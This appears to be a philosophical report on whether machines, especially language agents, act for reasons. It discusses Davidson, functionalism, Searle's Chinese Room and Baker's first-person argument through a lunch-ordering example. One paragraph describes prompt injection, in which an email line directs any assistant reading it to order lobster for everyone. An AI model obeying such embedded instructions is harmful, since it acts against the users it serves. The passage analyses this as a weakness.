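# Do machines act for reasons? The arguments that they do, and how those who deny it can answer

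## What acting for a reason is, and the claim that machines do not do it

The philosophy of action studies what people do, as opposed to what happens to them. One of its central notions is acting for a reason. Someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining acts for a reason. She sees the rain as counting in favor of taking the umbrella, and that is why she takes it. Someone who sneezes does not sneeze for a reason, although something caused the sneeze.

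Machines also do things, in some sense of "do". They move money, book flights and steer themselves around rocks on Mars. Some philosophers hold that machines never do anything for a reason. In this report, that claim is called the denial, and anyone who holds it is a denier. An argument that machines do act for reasons is an objection to the denial, and a denier's answer to it is a reply.

An office manager tells a piece of software to order lunch for Thursday's meeting. The software, which has access to the office email and a caterer's website, orders noodles in peanut sauce. An hour later, one of the guests mentions in an email that she is allergic to peanuts. The software reads the message, cancels the noodles and orders risotto. ("Reads" need only mean that the text goes in and that what the program does next depends on it.) The allergy clearly has something to do with the change, since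 the noodles would have stayed if the guest had written about her new job instead. But was the allergy the software's reason for changing the order, as it would have been the manager's if she had changed it herself, or was it only a cause, as cold air causes a thermostat to switch on the heating?

Whether machines act for reasons has practical importance. If machines are going to make important decisions for us, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2021) argues in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, it matters that they make them for reasons. The answer also bears on responsibility. Suppose the software had passed over the email and the guest had ended up in hospital. Whether it makes sense to blame the software, as well as the manager or the company that built it, depends on what a moral agent has to be. According to *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, some accounts may require moral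 agents to respond to moral reasons and to be able to justify their moral judgements. On such accounts, if machines do not act for reasons, only people can be blamed. Moral status, meaning whether a thing matters morally for its own sake, is a separate issue, but philosophers often treat it alongside agency, as Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) do in their analysis of AI systems.

### Three kinds of reason

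The word "reason" does at least three jobs, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. The guest's allergy counted in favour of a different lunch even before her email arrived. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why something happened, including causes the agent never considered. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which an agent acts.

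Sandis uses the example of a missed lecture to distinguish motivating reasons from merely explanatory ones. If someone oversleeps and misses a lecture, his oversleeping explains his absence, so it is a reason why he missed it. But it is not a reason for which he missed it, since he was asleep and never decided that his oversleeping favoured staying away. If he keeps oversleeping and sees his doctor about it, however, his oversleeping is a consideration he acts on. Sandis calls reasons of this kind "agential reasons".

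A person can also act for a motivating reason that is not a normative reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into thinking her unfaithful. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, but she is faithful, so on the usual view he has no normative reason to kill her. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing, but when he acts he is thinking about her supposed infidelity rather than about his own beliefs.

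The lunch order could go wrong in the same way if the guest has misread her test results and can safely eat peanuts. The software still drops the noodles, but an explanation has to cite what the email contained, because there is no allergy to cite. If the software has a motivating reason at all, it is the supposed allergy.

Distinguishing the three kinds of reason removes most of the disagreement about machines. Deniers can agree that the allergy is a normative reason for somebody to change the order. (Some of them doubt that anything is ever a reason *for* a machine, but they use this as a step towards a conclusion about what machines act on.) Deniers can also agree that there are explanatory reasons for what a machine does. Sandis points out that we can explain why a machine behaved as it did by citing how its makers programmed it, which he calls the structuring cause, and what surroundings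 it was in, which he calls the triggering cause. In the lunch case, the email is the trigger, and the structuring cause is everything that made the software respond to such an email by changing the order.

So the dispute is only about motivating reasons. An objection that shows only that the email made a difference to the order does not refute the claim that machines do not act for reasons, because temperature also makes a difference to what a thermostat does.

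### What kind of software this is

An older program might have managed the lunch order with a hand-written rule that removed every dish with peanuts if an email contained the word "peanut". Few people would say the allergy was that program's reason for removing the dishes. The systems that have revived the debate work differently.

They are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. In training, the program starts with a very large set of adjustable numbers and works through an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the prediction would have been slightly better. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Nobody has to write a rule about peanuts. Even if the guest's email never mentioned peanuts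 and said only that satay makes her throat swell up, a good language model would probably still produce the right order.

A language model by itself only produces text. A language agent is a language model joined to memory, tools and a loop that lets it plan and act. In the lunch case, the tools are the mailbox and the caterer's order form. The loop passes the new email to the model as text, the model writes a command to cancel the noodles, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. Engineers call these systems agents because computer scientists use the word broadly. Many philosophers reserve it for things that act intentionally, so the name alone doesn't show that a language agent is an agent in their sense.

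Many of these systems also go through reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, the result is scored, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Machine Intentions*, the philosopher Don Berkich (2018) illustrates what learning changes with a wind-up toy car that follows the notches on a plastic disk, so that whoever cuts the notches fixes the route. He then imagines a car with a destination, which adjusts its own notches according to whether it is getting closer or farther away. Nobody specified this second car's route, though someone else may have chosen its destination.

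A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before its answer or action. For the lunch order, the model might write that one guest can't eat peanuts and the noodles have peanut sauce, so it should replace the noodles. That looks just like a person's practical reasoning, which ends in an action or an intention rather than only a belief. We need experiments to find out whether the text reflects what actually produced the new order, because we can't tell by reading it more closely.

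### Davidson's account

What, then, would make the allergy the software's reason? The natural place to start is Donald Davidson's account of action, which he first set out in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". According to Davidson, an agent acts for a reason when a favourable attitude to an outcome and a belief that the act will bring it about cause the act in the right way. Berkich breaks the account into three conditions. An agent does A with the intention of achieving B if and only if:

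1. the agent has a favourable attitude towards achieving B;
2. the agent believes that by doing A it will achieve B;
3. this attitude and this belief cause the agent to do A, and cause it in the right way.

If the manager had changed the order herself, it would be easy to say how she met the conditions. She wants her guests to stay well and believes that getting rid of the noodles will keep them well, and this desire and belief together lead her to get rid of the noodles.

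The third condition is needed because people can have a reason for doing something, do it, and still not do it for that reason. The manager might know about the allergy and care about it, yet switch to risotto purely because it is cheaper. Davidson proposes that the difference is causal. She was concerned for the guest, but that concern did not cause her to make the switch. One attraction of this view is that it gives experimenters predictions to test about what would have happened otherwise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Othello would not have killed Desdemona if he had not believed her unfaithful, or if he had cared nothing for his reputation. If the allergy was the manager's reason, then removing either her belief in the allergy or her concern for the guest should, other things being equal, leave the noodles on the order.

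Davidson's reasons are pairs of mental states, whereas a motivating reason is a consideration, such as the allergy. The Encyclopedia classes Davidson's pairs as, in effect, explanatory reasons. Jonathan Dancy, a leading critic of the view that reasons are mental states, argues that this view would make it impossible to act for a good reason, because good reasons are facts and a mental state is never a fact. The disagreement matters less for machines, because even philosophers on Dancy's side accept that the allergy cannot motivate someone who neither knows nor believes that there is an allergy. So a machine with nothing like knowledge or belief would act for no reasons on either view, and one can take Davidson's conditions as an account of when an agent acts on a consideration it believes.

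Much of the remaining difficulty is in saying what "in the right way" means. Berkich illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Davidson. Smith wants to fly to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London", believing it will take him there. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to London, England, and Smith never finds out. His desire and belief helped cause him to arrive where he wanted to go, but his intention was fulfilled only by accident. Philosophers call this a wayward, or deviant, causal chain.

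Smith boarded the plane for a reason, and the causal chain went wrong only afterwards. Geert Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, distinguishes such cases from ones where the chain goes wrong before there is any action. In Davidson's example of the second kind, a mountaineer wants to be rid of the other man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief cause the same movement he would have made if he had acted on them, but he does not let go intentionally.

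The same thing could happen with the lunch order. Grant, for the sake of argument, that the software has a state that amounts to wanting the guests to stay well and another that amounts to believing that the noodles would harm one of them. Suppose that these states overload its memory, the program restarts, and it then places the caterer's default order, which happens to be risotto. The software had the right attitudes, they caused the change, and the change was the right one given the allergy, but the allergy still wasn't the software's reason for making it.

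Can anyone say what the right way is? Davidson came to think that the attempt was hopeless. On Keil's reading, shutting out every deviant case would take exceptionless laws connecting attitudes with actions, and Davidson argued that there are none. Others have tried. Jerome Shaffer suggested, in effect, that things must go according to the agent's plan, but Keil objects that events always differ a little from what we planned, and that our plans leave most of the details open anyway. Alvin Goldman wanted to hand the question over to neurophysiology. Keil's answer is that nature draws no line between normal and deviant chains: nothing in the mountaineer's nerves breaks any natural law, and a physiologist would have no cause to single them out. Alfred Mele imagines agents so wired that outside interference with the normal control of their muscles simply shuts that control down, which would deal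 with the mountaineer, though Mele leaves open whether human beings are built like that. (An engineer could presumably try to build a machine that is.)

Someone who thinks the lunch software meets Davidson's conditions has to give some grounds for thinking that its states produced the risotto order in the ordinary way and not as in the restart. But someone who denies that machines act for reasons can't demand a complete definition of "the right way" before taking the objection seriously, because nobody has one for people either.

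### The form of the denial

Berkich gives a pattern that fits most arguments for the denial:

1. If something is an original agent, it must have property P.
2. No machine can have property P.
3. So no machine can be an original agent.

An "original" agent is one whose agency doesn't derive from someone else's. On the sceptic's view, a Mars rover that picks a path around an obstacle is only extending the agency of the people who designed it. Those who deny that machines act for reasons can use the same argument to explain the lunch example. There was a motivating reason for the change, but it was the manager's. She wanted her guests fed safely, and she used the software to do it.

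The pattern is logically valid, so everything depends on P. Berkich's standard is that the argument is stronger the more clearly agency requires P and the more clearly being a machine excludes it. It is hard to do well on both counts. If P is the ability to change course when circumstances change, then acting for reasons plausibly requires it, but the lunch software seems to have it. If P is having been born and brought up, no machine has it, but it is hard to see why acting for a reason should depend on it. Deniers need something in between, and they have proposed four main candidates:

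- A first-person viewpoint: an agent must be able to think of itself as "I", which Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that no computer can do.
- Recognition of reasons as reasons: an agent must take the consideration to count in favour of the act, over and above responding to it.
- Goals of its own: an agent's aims must not be merely ones that its makers or users gave it, and Formosa and colleagues deny current AI systems genuine agency partly because those systems work within pre-programmed objectives.
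- Something that is good for the agent: reasons for action depend on goods, and machines, as Evangelian Collings (2018), in *Bonum ex machina*, argues, do not stand in the right relation to them.

The demands for goals of one's own and for a good resemble views in the theory of human action, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* surveys. Christine Korsgaard holds that behaviour is a full-fledged action only if it comes from the person as a whole, not just a part of her. Elizabeth Anscombe picked out intentional actions by the question "Why?". Someone cancelling the noodles might answer that she is getting the peanuts out of the lunch and, when asked why again, that she is doing it so that nobody falls ill. Anscombe thought the answers must eventually reach something that shows the point of the whole activity, such as health or pleasure,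 or we can't make sense of it as an action. The lunch software could print all of these answers, but a denier who follows Anscombe will ask whether anybody's health is a point *for the software*, or only for the manager and her guests.

Deniers also differ over the word "can" in the second premise. Berkich reads Baker's 1981 argument as ruling out agency in principle for any machine. Formosa and colleagues limit their claim to current systems and leave the question open for future ones. One existing machine that acts for a reason would refute both claims. A convincing description of a possible machine that does so would refute only the claim about all machines. A finding that today's language agents lack P would do little to support that broader claim.

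An objector can argue that some machine has P, or that acting for a reason does not require P. Davidson's account gives some support to the second argument, since it requires only a favourable attitude, a belief and the right causal connection, and on its face includes none of the four candidates.

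## The argument from the roles of belief, desire and intention

On Davidson's account, the allergy was the software's reason for changing the order only if the software had a belief about the allergy and a favourable attitude that the change would serve. An objector therefore has to explain how a program could have beliefs and attitudes at all. The usual explanation is functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour. Added to Davidson's account, it gives this argument:

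1. To have a belief, a desire or an intention is to have a state that plays a certain causal role.
2. Some machines have states that play those roles.
3. Those states cause what the machine does, in the right way, and they rationalise it, meaning that they make it a sensible thing to do given what the machine believes and wants.
4. Anything whose beliefs, desires and intentions cause and rationalise what it does, in the right way, acts for reasons.
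5. So some machines act for reasons.

The fourth premise is close to Davidson's view. Deniers who require more of an agent than he did, such as goals of its own, will reject it. Deniers who accept it have to find a fault in at least one of the first three.

### Beliefs as jobs

Anything that takes the cap off a bottle is a bottle opener, whether it's steel or plastic. Functionalists think that a state is likewise a belief or a desire because of the job it does, and that this job can be described without mentioning brain cells.

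*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes an early version that Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. Putnam identified a creature's mental states with the states of an idealised computer, called a Turing machine, that describes how the creature's mind works. On his view, a state is a belief because of how it relates to the other states, and perhaps also to inputs and outputs.

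David Lewis's version, from 1972, includes a method for finding the roles. We collect the platitudes about the mind that everybody accepts. People who read that a guest can't eat peanuts usually come to believe it, for example, and people who believe it and want her to stay well usually keep peanuts off her plate. Then we take out the mental words and put letters in their place:

> There are states *b* and *d* such that reading that a guest can't eat peanuts tends to cause *b*, and *b* and *d* together tend to cause the removal of peanuts from her lunch.

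Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence. A full Ramsey sentence would contain all the platitudes, so *b* would also have to produce the right answer when someone asks whether the guest would like some satay. The belief and the desire are whatever states make the whole sentence true. If states of a computer make it true, the computer has a belief and a desire.

Some functionalists, called psychofunctionalists, take the roles from the scientific theory of human cognition rather than from common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that language agents may not fill these roles, because their internal workings are so unlike ours. Someone who denies that machines act for reasons could therefore adopt psychofunctionalism. But critics call the view chauvinistic, because it implies that an alien who argued, made plans and kept appointments would have no beliefs if its memory worked differently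 enough from ours.

Philosophers also disagree about whether belief depends on consciousness. Eric Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences among the things that make up a belief. On his view, an unconscious machine with all the other dispositions would be a borderline believer, which suggests that it would also be a borderline case of acting for reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that most theories of belief do not require consciousness.

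### Agents that keep their beliefs in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are mainly interested in whether things can go well or badly for an AI system, but their case starts with beliefs and desires. Their chief example is a set of language agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and placed in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent begins with a written backstory that includes its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations in English in a file called the memory stream. It uses a language model, GPT-3.5, to score the memories for importance, pick out the relevant ones and draw general conclusions from them. Each day the model writes a plan, which the program also adds to the file. The agent follows the plan unless events lead to a revision.

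One agent's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do at the party, and it used their answers in its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's beliefs with its stored sentences about how things are, and its desires with those about what it wants. They test this against several theories, including Robert Stalnaker's. He holds that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something, on his view, is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires, whatever they are, if it and your other beliefs were true. The definitions depend on each other, so we have to check the whole pattern of behaviour at once, and the agent's party planning fits both.

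Jerry Fodor asks for more than dispositions. He thinks there must be inner states that have content, cause things, and mostly obey the generalisations of common sense. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the files pass this test too. The sentences are in English, so they have content, and what the agent does depends on which sentences the files contain.

Suppose that the lunch software works in the same way:

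1. The manager's instruction goes into the file as a goal, to order lunch for Thursday's meeting.
2. The software orders noodles in peanut sauce and records the order.
3. The guest's email arrives. The model summarises it as "One guest is allergic to peanuts" and gives it a high score for importance.
4. The program passes the goal, the order and the allergy to the model, which writes a plan to cancel the noodles and get risotto.
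5. The plan goes into the file, and ordinary software carries it out.

The sentence about the allergy does what a belief does. It came from evidence, it stays in place, and it affects the order only together with a goal. If someone deleted it before step 4, the noodles would stay in the order. If the goal were to order the cheapest lunch regardless of who could eat it, the noodles might stay in the order even if the sentence weren't deleted. The plan does some of what an intention does, since it settles what to do and controls the later steps.

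The third premise also looks more plausible here than in the case where the program restarts and risotto arrives by default. What the stored states were about made no difference in that case, but it does here, because the noodles would have stayed if the email had mentioned shellfish instead. This is some evidence that the causal chain is the ordinary kind, although the file doesn't show what happens inside the language model between the stored sentences and the plan.

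One difficulty is that the desire that makes sense of the change isn't in the file, since the manager's instruction doesn't mention anybody's health. The model must have supplied it, having learned from its training text that people order lunch for guests to eat. On Stalnaker's view that may be enough, because having the desire is just being disposed to order food the guests can safely eat. On Fodor's view the desire would have to be represented somewhere, and we would have to look for that representation inside the model.

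### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, do not start from sentences in a file. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The lunch order seems to involve all of them:

1. Representation is the capacity to detect and represent the surroundings, one's own state and the behaviours available. The software has the email, the current order and the caterer's menu.
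2. Goal-directedness is the capacity to have goals and put resources into achieving them. The software's goal is to get lunch for the meeting, and it spends computing time on that.
3. Expectation combines the first two capacities to give each available behaviour an expected value. Risotto does better than noodles once one of the guests can't eat the noodles.
4. Decision-making is the capacity to select a behaviour and start it. The software sends the cancellation.
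5. Planning and self-monitoring allow a system to carry out a sequence of actions over time. The software cancels one dish, orders another and checks that the caterer has confirmed.
6. Learning is the capacity to notice that things haven't gone as expected and to revise the expectations. If the risotto turns out to be sold out, the software looks for something else.
7. Autonomy is the capacity to do all this more or less without outside control. Nobody tells the software to drop the noodles.

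Chai and Railton say that these capacities form a "functional kind". Together they let a system pursue a goal over time and through changing circumstances, which none of them could do alone. A goal is no use to a system that can't tell what is going on around it, and plans become outdated unless the system can learn that they have failed. This version of the objection would still work if the software stored its information as strings of numbers that nobody could read.

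The lunch software does better on some of the capacities than on others. Expectation is doubtful, since nothing in a language agent has to work out a value for each dish, and Chai and Railton consider the ability of such systems to reason about what would happen if things were different "relatively shallow". Its autonomy is also limited. People still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, and the agents are free mainly in how they pursue them. (Whether a goal that comes from somebody else can give an agent reasons is a separate dispute.)

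Chai and Railton offer an account of agency, so an objector who uses it still has to argue from agency to acting for reasons. The simplest way is to say that the first capacity supplies something like beliefs, the second something like desires and the fifth something like intentions, and then to rely on Davidson for the rest of the argument.

### Do the attitudes hold still?

A denier can accept functionalism and reply that nothing in the machine fills the roles. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language agents have difficulty meeting any of the usual criteria for agency, because of four features of the language models inside them. A model keeps no record from one use to the next. The same input can produce different outputs, and small changes of wording can have large effects. Everything also reaches the model as text, so it deals with descriptions of things rather than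 with the things themselves. Adding a memory file helps, but in their view the file is only more text for the model to process, and the agent's "mental state" is something we infer from its successive outputs.

On this view, the model retained nothing from ordering the noodles. An hour later it received text that happened to mention noodles, and if that text had been slightly different, the model might have left them on the order.

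The first of two objections is that the attitudes belong to the surrounding program instead of the model. A functionalist can accept this without giving up the argument, because the claim was about the whole system, and a state stored in a file can play the role of a belief or desire as well as one stored anywhere else. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model to a cerebral cortex, and we attribute a person's actions to the person, not to her cortex. But the state does have to play that role, so a file labelled "beliefs" that no part of the system ever consulted would contain no beliefs.

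Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have a test for whether the software is only a puppet. A marionette could behave in arbitrarily complicated ways and still have no beliefs. They suggest that this is because we have to explain each of its movements by the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. The lunch software seems to pass the test, because we can explain why it cancelled the noodles without mentioning anyone else's thoughts about cancelling them. The manager hadn't read the email, and whoever wrote the program had never heard of this guest.

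The second complaint is that the attitudes are unstable. But a single action doesn't need much stability. Someone who will have forgotten about the allergy by Friday can still act on it on Thursday, and Perrier and Bennett ask only for a minimal continuity over time. To the objection that people vary too, they reply that a human being persists however anyone describes her, whereas a language agent's persistence depends on how it is described. That may be true, but it bears on whether this is the same agent as last week's. The software's states this morning could still have played the roles of a belief and a desire.

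Sensitivity to wording is more serious. Suppose the software cancels the noodles when the guest writes that she is allergic to peanuts, but keeps them when she writes that satay makes her throat close up. Then the state that caused the cancellation was responding to a phrase, and there is little reason to call it a belief about an allergy. Perrier and Bennett accept that how often real agents fail like this is an empirical question. The studies of wording they cite date from 2021 to 2024, so this evidence can't settle the question for the agents people use now.

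Deniers have a better point about the difference between believing and wanting. Suppose the guest's email ends with a line telling any office assistant who reads it to order lobster for everyone. A human assistant would come to believe that the guest wants lobster. A language agent might just order it, because instructions and information both reach the model as text. Engineers call this prompt injection, and Perrier and Bennett list it among the weaknesses of agents that use tools. In our ordinary picture of the mind, learning what a stranger wants doesn't automatically make you want it too. A system in which evidence can so easily become a goal fits Lewis's platitudes less well than the Smallville party suggests.

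This reply probably works against a language model on its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini grant that it isn't clear whether a bare language model has stable enough desires to be an agent. Against language agents, the reply gives us reason to doubt the second premise when an agent is easily disrupted, but less reason as agents become more stable. It can't show that no machine has states that fill the roles.

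### The Chinese Room

An English sentence in a file has content for people who read English. In 1980, John Searle used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that it has none for the program.

A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. Slips of paper with Chinese characters come in through a slot. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes back other shapes. The rules are so good that Chinese speakers outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he has no idea what any of the slips mean.

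Suppose the slips are office emails and the answers go to a caterer. A slip about peanuts comes in, the man follows his rules, and his answer changes the order from noodles to risotto. He doesn't know that anyone has an allergy, or even that there is a lunch. Searle argues that a computer running the same program would have nothing that the man lacks, since it too only handles symbols according to their shapes. If that is right, the first premise is false, because something plays the role of a belief about the allergy even though there is no such belief.

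The best-known response is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room, with its rule book, slips and records, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

It isn't clear that this helps Searle. Functionalism never implied that the man has the belief. The state that changes the lunch order doesn't combine with anything *he* wants. He may hate to see people fall ill, but he feels no concern for anybody when the slip about peanuts comes through, because that state plays no part in his own thinking. If somebody asks him in English why he cancelled the noodles, he'll say he was following the rules, whereas the answer to the same question in Chinese will be about the guest. The functionalist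 expects this, because there are two sets of states in one head and they hardly interact. Searle thought it absurd that the second set amounted to understanding. Many people share that reaction, but it isn't a further argument, and the man's own ignorance can't be evidence that the second set falls short of understanding.

Someone who accepts the marionette test has a reason to say that Searle's room has no beliefs, because each slip leaves the room only because the man inside thinks it is the right shape to pass out. That reason doesn't apply to a computer, which contains no man. Searle could replace the man with clockwork, but then nobody inside could report that he understood nothing, and that report made the example persuasive.

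Another response is to put the program in a robot. If the symbols came from cameras and controlled a pair of arms, the symbol for "peanut" would be connected with peanuts. Searle replied that we could put the man inside the robot. The camera's output would reach him as more meaningless symbols, and he would move the arms without knowing it. Searle added that anyone who gives this response already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. Functionalists can accept that, because the causal roles they had in mind usually included links with the world. The lunch software has a few such links, since real emails come in and real food arrives, although the software only ever receives text. Chai and Railton distinguish digital agents like this one from embodied agents such as robots, which still have trouble with perception and movement and remain mostly in research or early deployment.

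Someone who denies that any machine acts for reasons needs an argument other than Searle's Chinese Room. Searle thought that our brains are machines and that they think. He denied that running the right program could be enough for thinking. So even if he was right, it would follow only that nothing acts for reasons merely because of the program it runs.

### The vacuum cleaner

Chai and Railton use the word "agent" broadly. They describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room, starts up now and then to check for dust, and switches itself on or off accordingly. They see little reason to deny it "some title to being an agent". They take the same view of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but can swim towards the light, dodge threats and find a place on the reef to settle. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but its movement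 wouldn't be organised around achieving anything.

A denier can reply that the dispute isn't about agency of this kind. The dust explains why the vacuum cleaner started, but hardly anyone would say that it started *for the reason that* the floor was dusty. I think most objectors should concede this.

Chai and Railton themselves say that more sophisticated agency involves further capacities, including logical reasoning, self-reflection and regulating oneself in light of norms. These capacities are closer to what philosophers mean by acting for reasons.

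The vacuum cleaner is also a problem for the fourth premise. If its dust reading counts as a belief and its target of a clean floor counts as a desire, Davidson's conditions seem to imply that it acts for a reason. To avoid that, an objector has to explain, without giving up functionalism, why the dust reading isn't a belief.

Stalnaker's phrase "whatever they are" means that a belief is supposed to serve any desires you happen to have. The sentence about the allergy could help the software choose a menu, warn the caterer or suggest a restaurant next spring. It would also help if the software wanted to make the guest ill. The dust reading only switches a motor on and off. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read Stalnaker more generously, and think that on his view even a simple learning system might have beliefs. But they also place machines on a spectrum, as they do animals, and put self-driving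 cars well below language agents because the cars' representations are much simpler. There will be unclear cases in the middle, as there are between earthworms and dogs.

So the reply succeeds against anyone who infers directly from the seven capacities that a machine acts for reasons. It is much weaker against the version of the argument that relies on stored beliefs and goals, since those have a flexibility that the vacuum cleaner lacks.

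### Baker's argument

All of these replies leave the door open to some future machine. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, tried to close it. Her argument has three premises:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to formulate intentions.
2. To formulate intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

It follows that machines are not agents. Baker treats the first premise as a matter of definition. She bases the second on Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend something is to think, and endorse, a thought of the form "I shall do A". If Jones intends to go home, he has to think of the person going home as "I", not merely as somebody who happens to be Jones. Intentions also depend on other first-person beliefs. Woodrow Wilson could not have intended to make the world safe for democracy without believing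 that he himself was in a position to influence other countries.

Baker argues that the first-person perspective is irreducible by imagining J. Johnson, a New York multimillionaire. Kidnappers hit him on the head and leave him in Vermont, where he wakes up with no memory of his life. He finds work on a sheep farm and reads about the missing millionaire J. Johnson. He now believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but he doesn't believe that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery, and at about the same time he reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he himself is wealthy and that J. Johnson isn't. Since he can have either belief without the other, they must be different beliefs, and no third-person description of J. Johnson can replace "I".

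Baker gives two arguments for the third premise. The first is that nobody could program a first-person perspective. Programs follow rules, and there is no rule for getting from facts about a person to the realisation that one *is* that person. Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer.

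Baker's second argument is about mistakes in using "I". If Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong about the heartburn, but she can't be wrong about whose it is. Baker describes a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and another computer, R. Q tells the two apart when it uses their names, but whenever it says "I", it answers as if it were R. Baker concludes that for a computer, "I" is just another name, which can be attached to the wrong thing.

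The case of Q shows that a machine can misuse the word "I", but not that every machine must, or that a machine which misuses the word has no other way of keeping track of itself. Baker also says that better hardware would change the picture only if computers could get into situations like J. Johnson's. Language agents arguably can. Suppose the lunch software's account is called Assistant 7, and the software reads that Assistant 7 may not spend more than fifty pounds. If nothing in its files connects that name with itself, it may order an expensive lunch. Once it also reads "You are Assistant 7", it looks for something cheaper. It is natural to describe this change by saying that the software first believed that Assistant 7 had a limit and only later believed that it had one itself.

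Baker could answer that "you" is only another name in the file. But this name is specially connected to what the system does, and it is hard to say what more the human "I" involves, unless it is consciousness.

### Acting without "I"

Berkich attacks the second premise and doesn't contest the claim that machines lack self-consciousness. Davidson's account contains no "I shall", but it does require the agent to believe that by doing A it will achieve B, which might seem to bring the first person back in. Berkich replies that this belief can be taken in two ways. The agent might think "By doing A, *I* will achieve B", which takes self-consciousness. Or it might believe this of a thing that is in fact itself, which needs only self-representation, such as a mark on a map. He thinks the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity came close to forming intentions in Davidson's sense. Mission control told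 them where to go, but they built their own maps and chose their routes by comparing slopes and obstacles. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone still has to show that computation can produce beliefs and desires.

He also argues that Baker asks too much of people. If Thog the caveman had to think "I shall climb this tree" before he climbed it, a sabre-toothed tiger would catch him. This argument is less convincing, because Baker says we can have intentions without putting them into words, and Castañeda's endorsing thought is a disposition, so Thog doesn't have to spend any time on it.

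The case of J. Johnson is also a problem for Berkich's main point. Suppose Johnson reads that J. Johnson could recover his fortune by phoning his lawyer. He believes this and may wish J. Johnson well, but he doesn't pick up the phone because he doesn't realize that he is J. Johnson. So it isn't enough to represent the thing that happens to be you. Something has to connect that representation to your own actions, and it remains open whether that connection has to be a thought.

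Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that action doesn't require first-person thought. Their example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes that he himself is about to be shot. They think we can explain his ducking without any first-person beliefs. François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that ducking will save François, so he ducks. They suggest that an agent could have many intentions that don't mention "I", along with a stock of actions it can perform, and that whenever an intention matches something in the stock, the action follows. They don't claim that people work like this. They need only one possible agent that does, because they oppose the claim that action *must* involve first-person thought.

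Cappelen and Dever's most useful case here is Robbie the Robot, who has a map of where everything in the world is. The map labels Robbie "R" and treats him like any other object, so he doesn't know, in any first-person sense, which object he is. When his builders tell him to put the book on the table, he finds the book nearest to R, reduces the distance between them and moves the book. Cappelen and Dever agree that so far he plausibly isn't acting, since he only does things on command. They then give him goals in the form of target maps, so that he monitors his surroundings and works to make them match a target. They see no reason to deny that he now acts, and think anyone who disagrees has to say what is missing without assuming the answer.

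A defender of Baker might say that Robbie has a first-person perspective after all, since the parts of the map that represent his arms also guide his motors. Cappelen and Dever answer that if a first-person belief is just whatever sort of belief it takes to produce action, then action requires one only by definition. Baker therefore faces a dilemma. If the connection between map and motors is enough for a first-person perspective, machines can have one, and if it isn't, Robbie seems to act without one.

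Their other examples are less secure. They say that Apple acted for a reason when it added an edge-to-edge display to its phone, because it wanted a larger market share, and that Apple doesn't need first-person beliefs. But Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini deny that companies really have beliefs, because everything a company does depends on what its employees think about the company doing it. An objector can't rely on both claims. Robbie is the safer example, although he too needs real beliefs and goals to act for reasons. Cappelen and Dever's argument is about whether such beliefs must be first-personal, not whether a robot can have them.

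Baker later changed her position. In 1981, she had allowed that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, but held that they couldn't have the thoughts that full agency requires. Berkich reports that she came to distinguish a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and many animals have, from a robust one, which only persons have. On this later view, a dog that wants her bone and digs where she buried it is reasoning about what to do from her own point of view, although she has no concept of herself. The dog is therefore a minimal kind of agent, and the robust perspective matters for agents who can reflect on their reasons and be morally responsible.

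If the dog digs for a reason, then acting for a reason doesn't require the thought "I shall", and the second premise is false, at least as a premise about acting for reasons. Baker's argument may still show something about reflective and moral agency if machines can't have the robust perspective, but her case that they can't rests on the claims about rules and about the word "I". Berkich also points out that children normally acquire the robust perspective as they grow up and that Baker doesn't explain how, which makes it hard to be sure that a machine never could.

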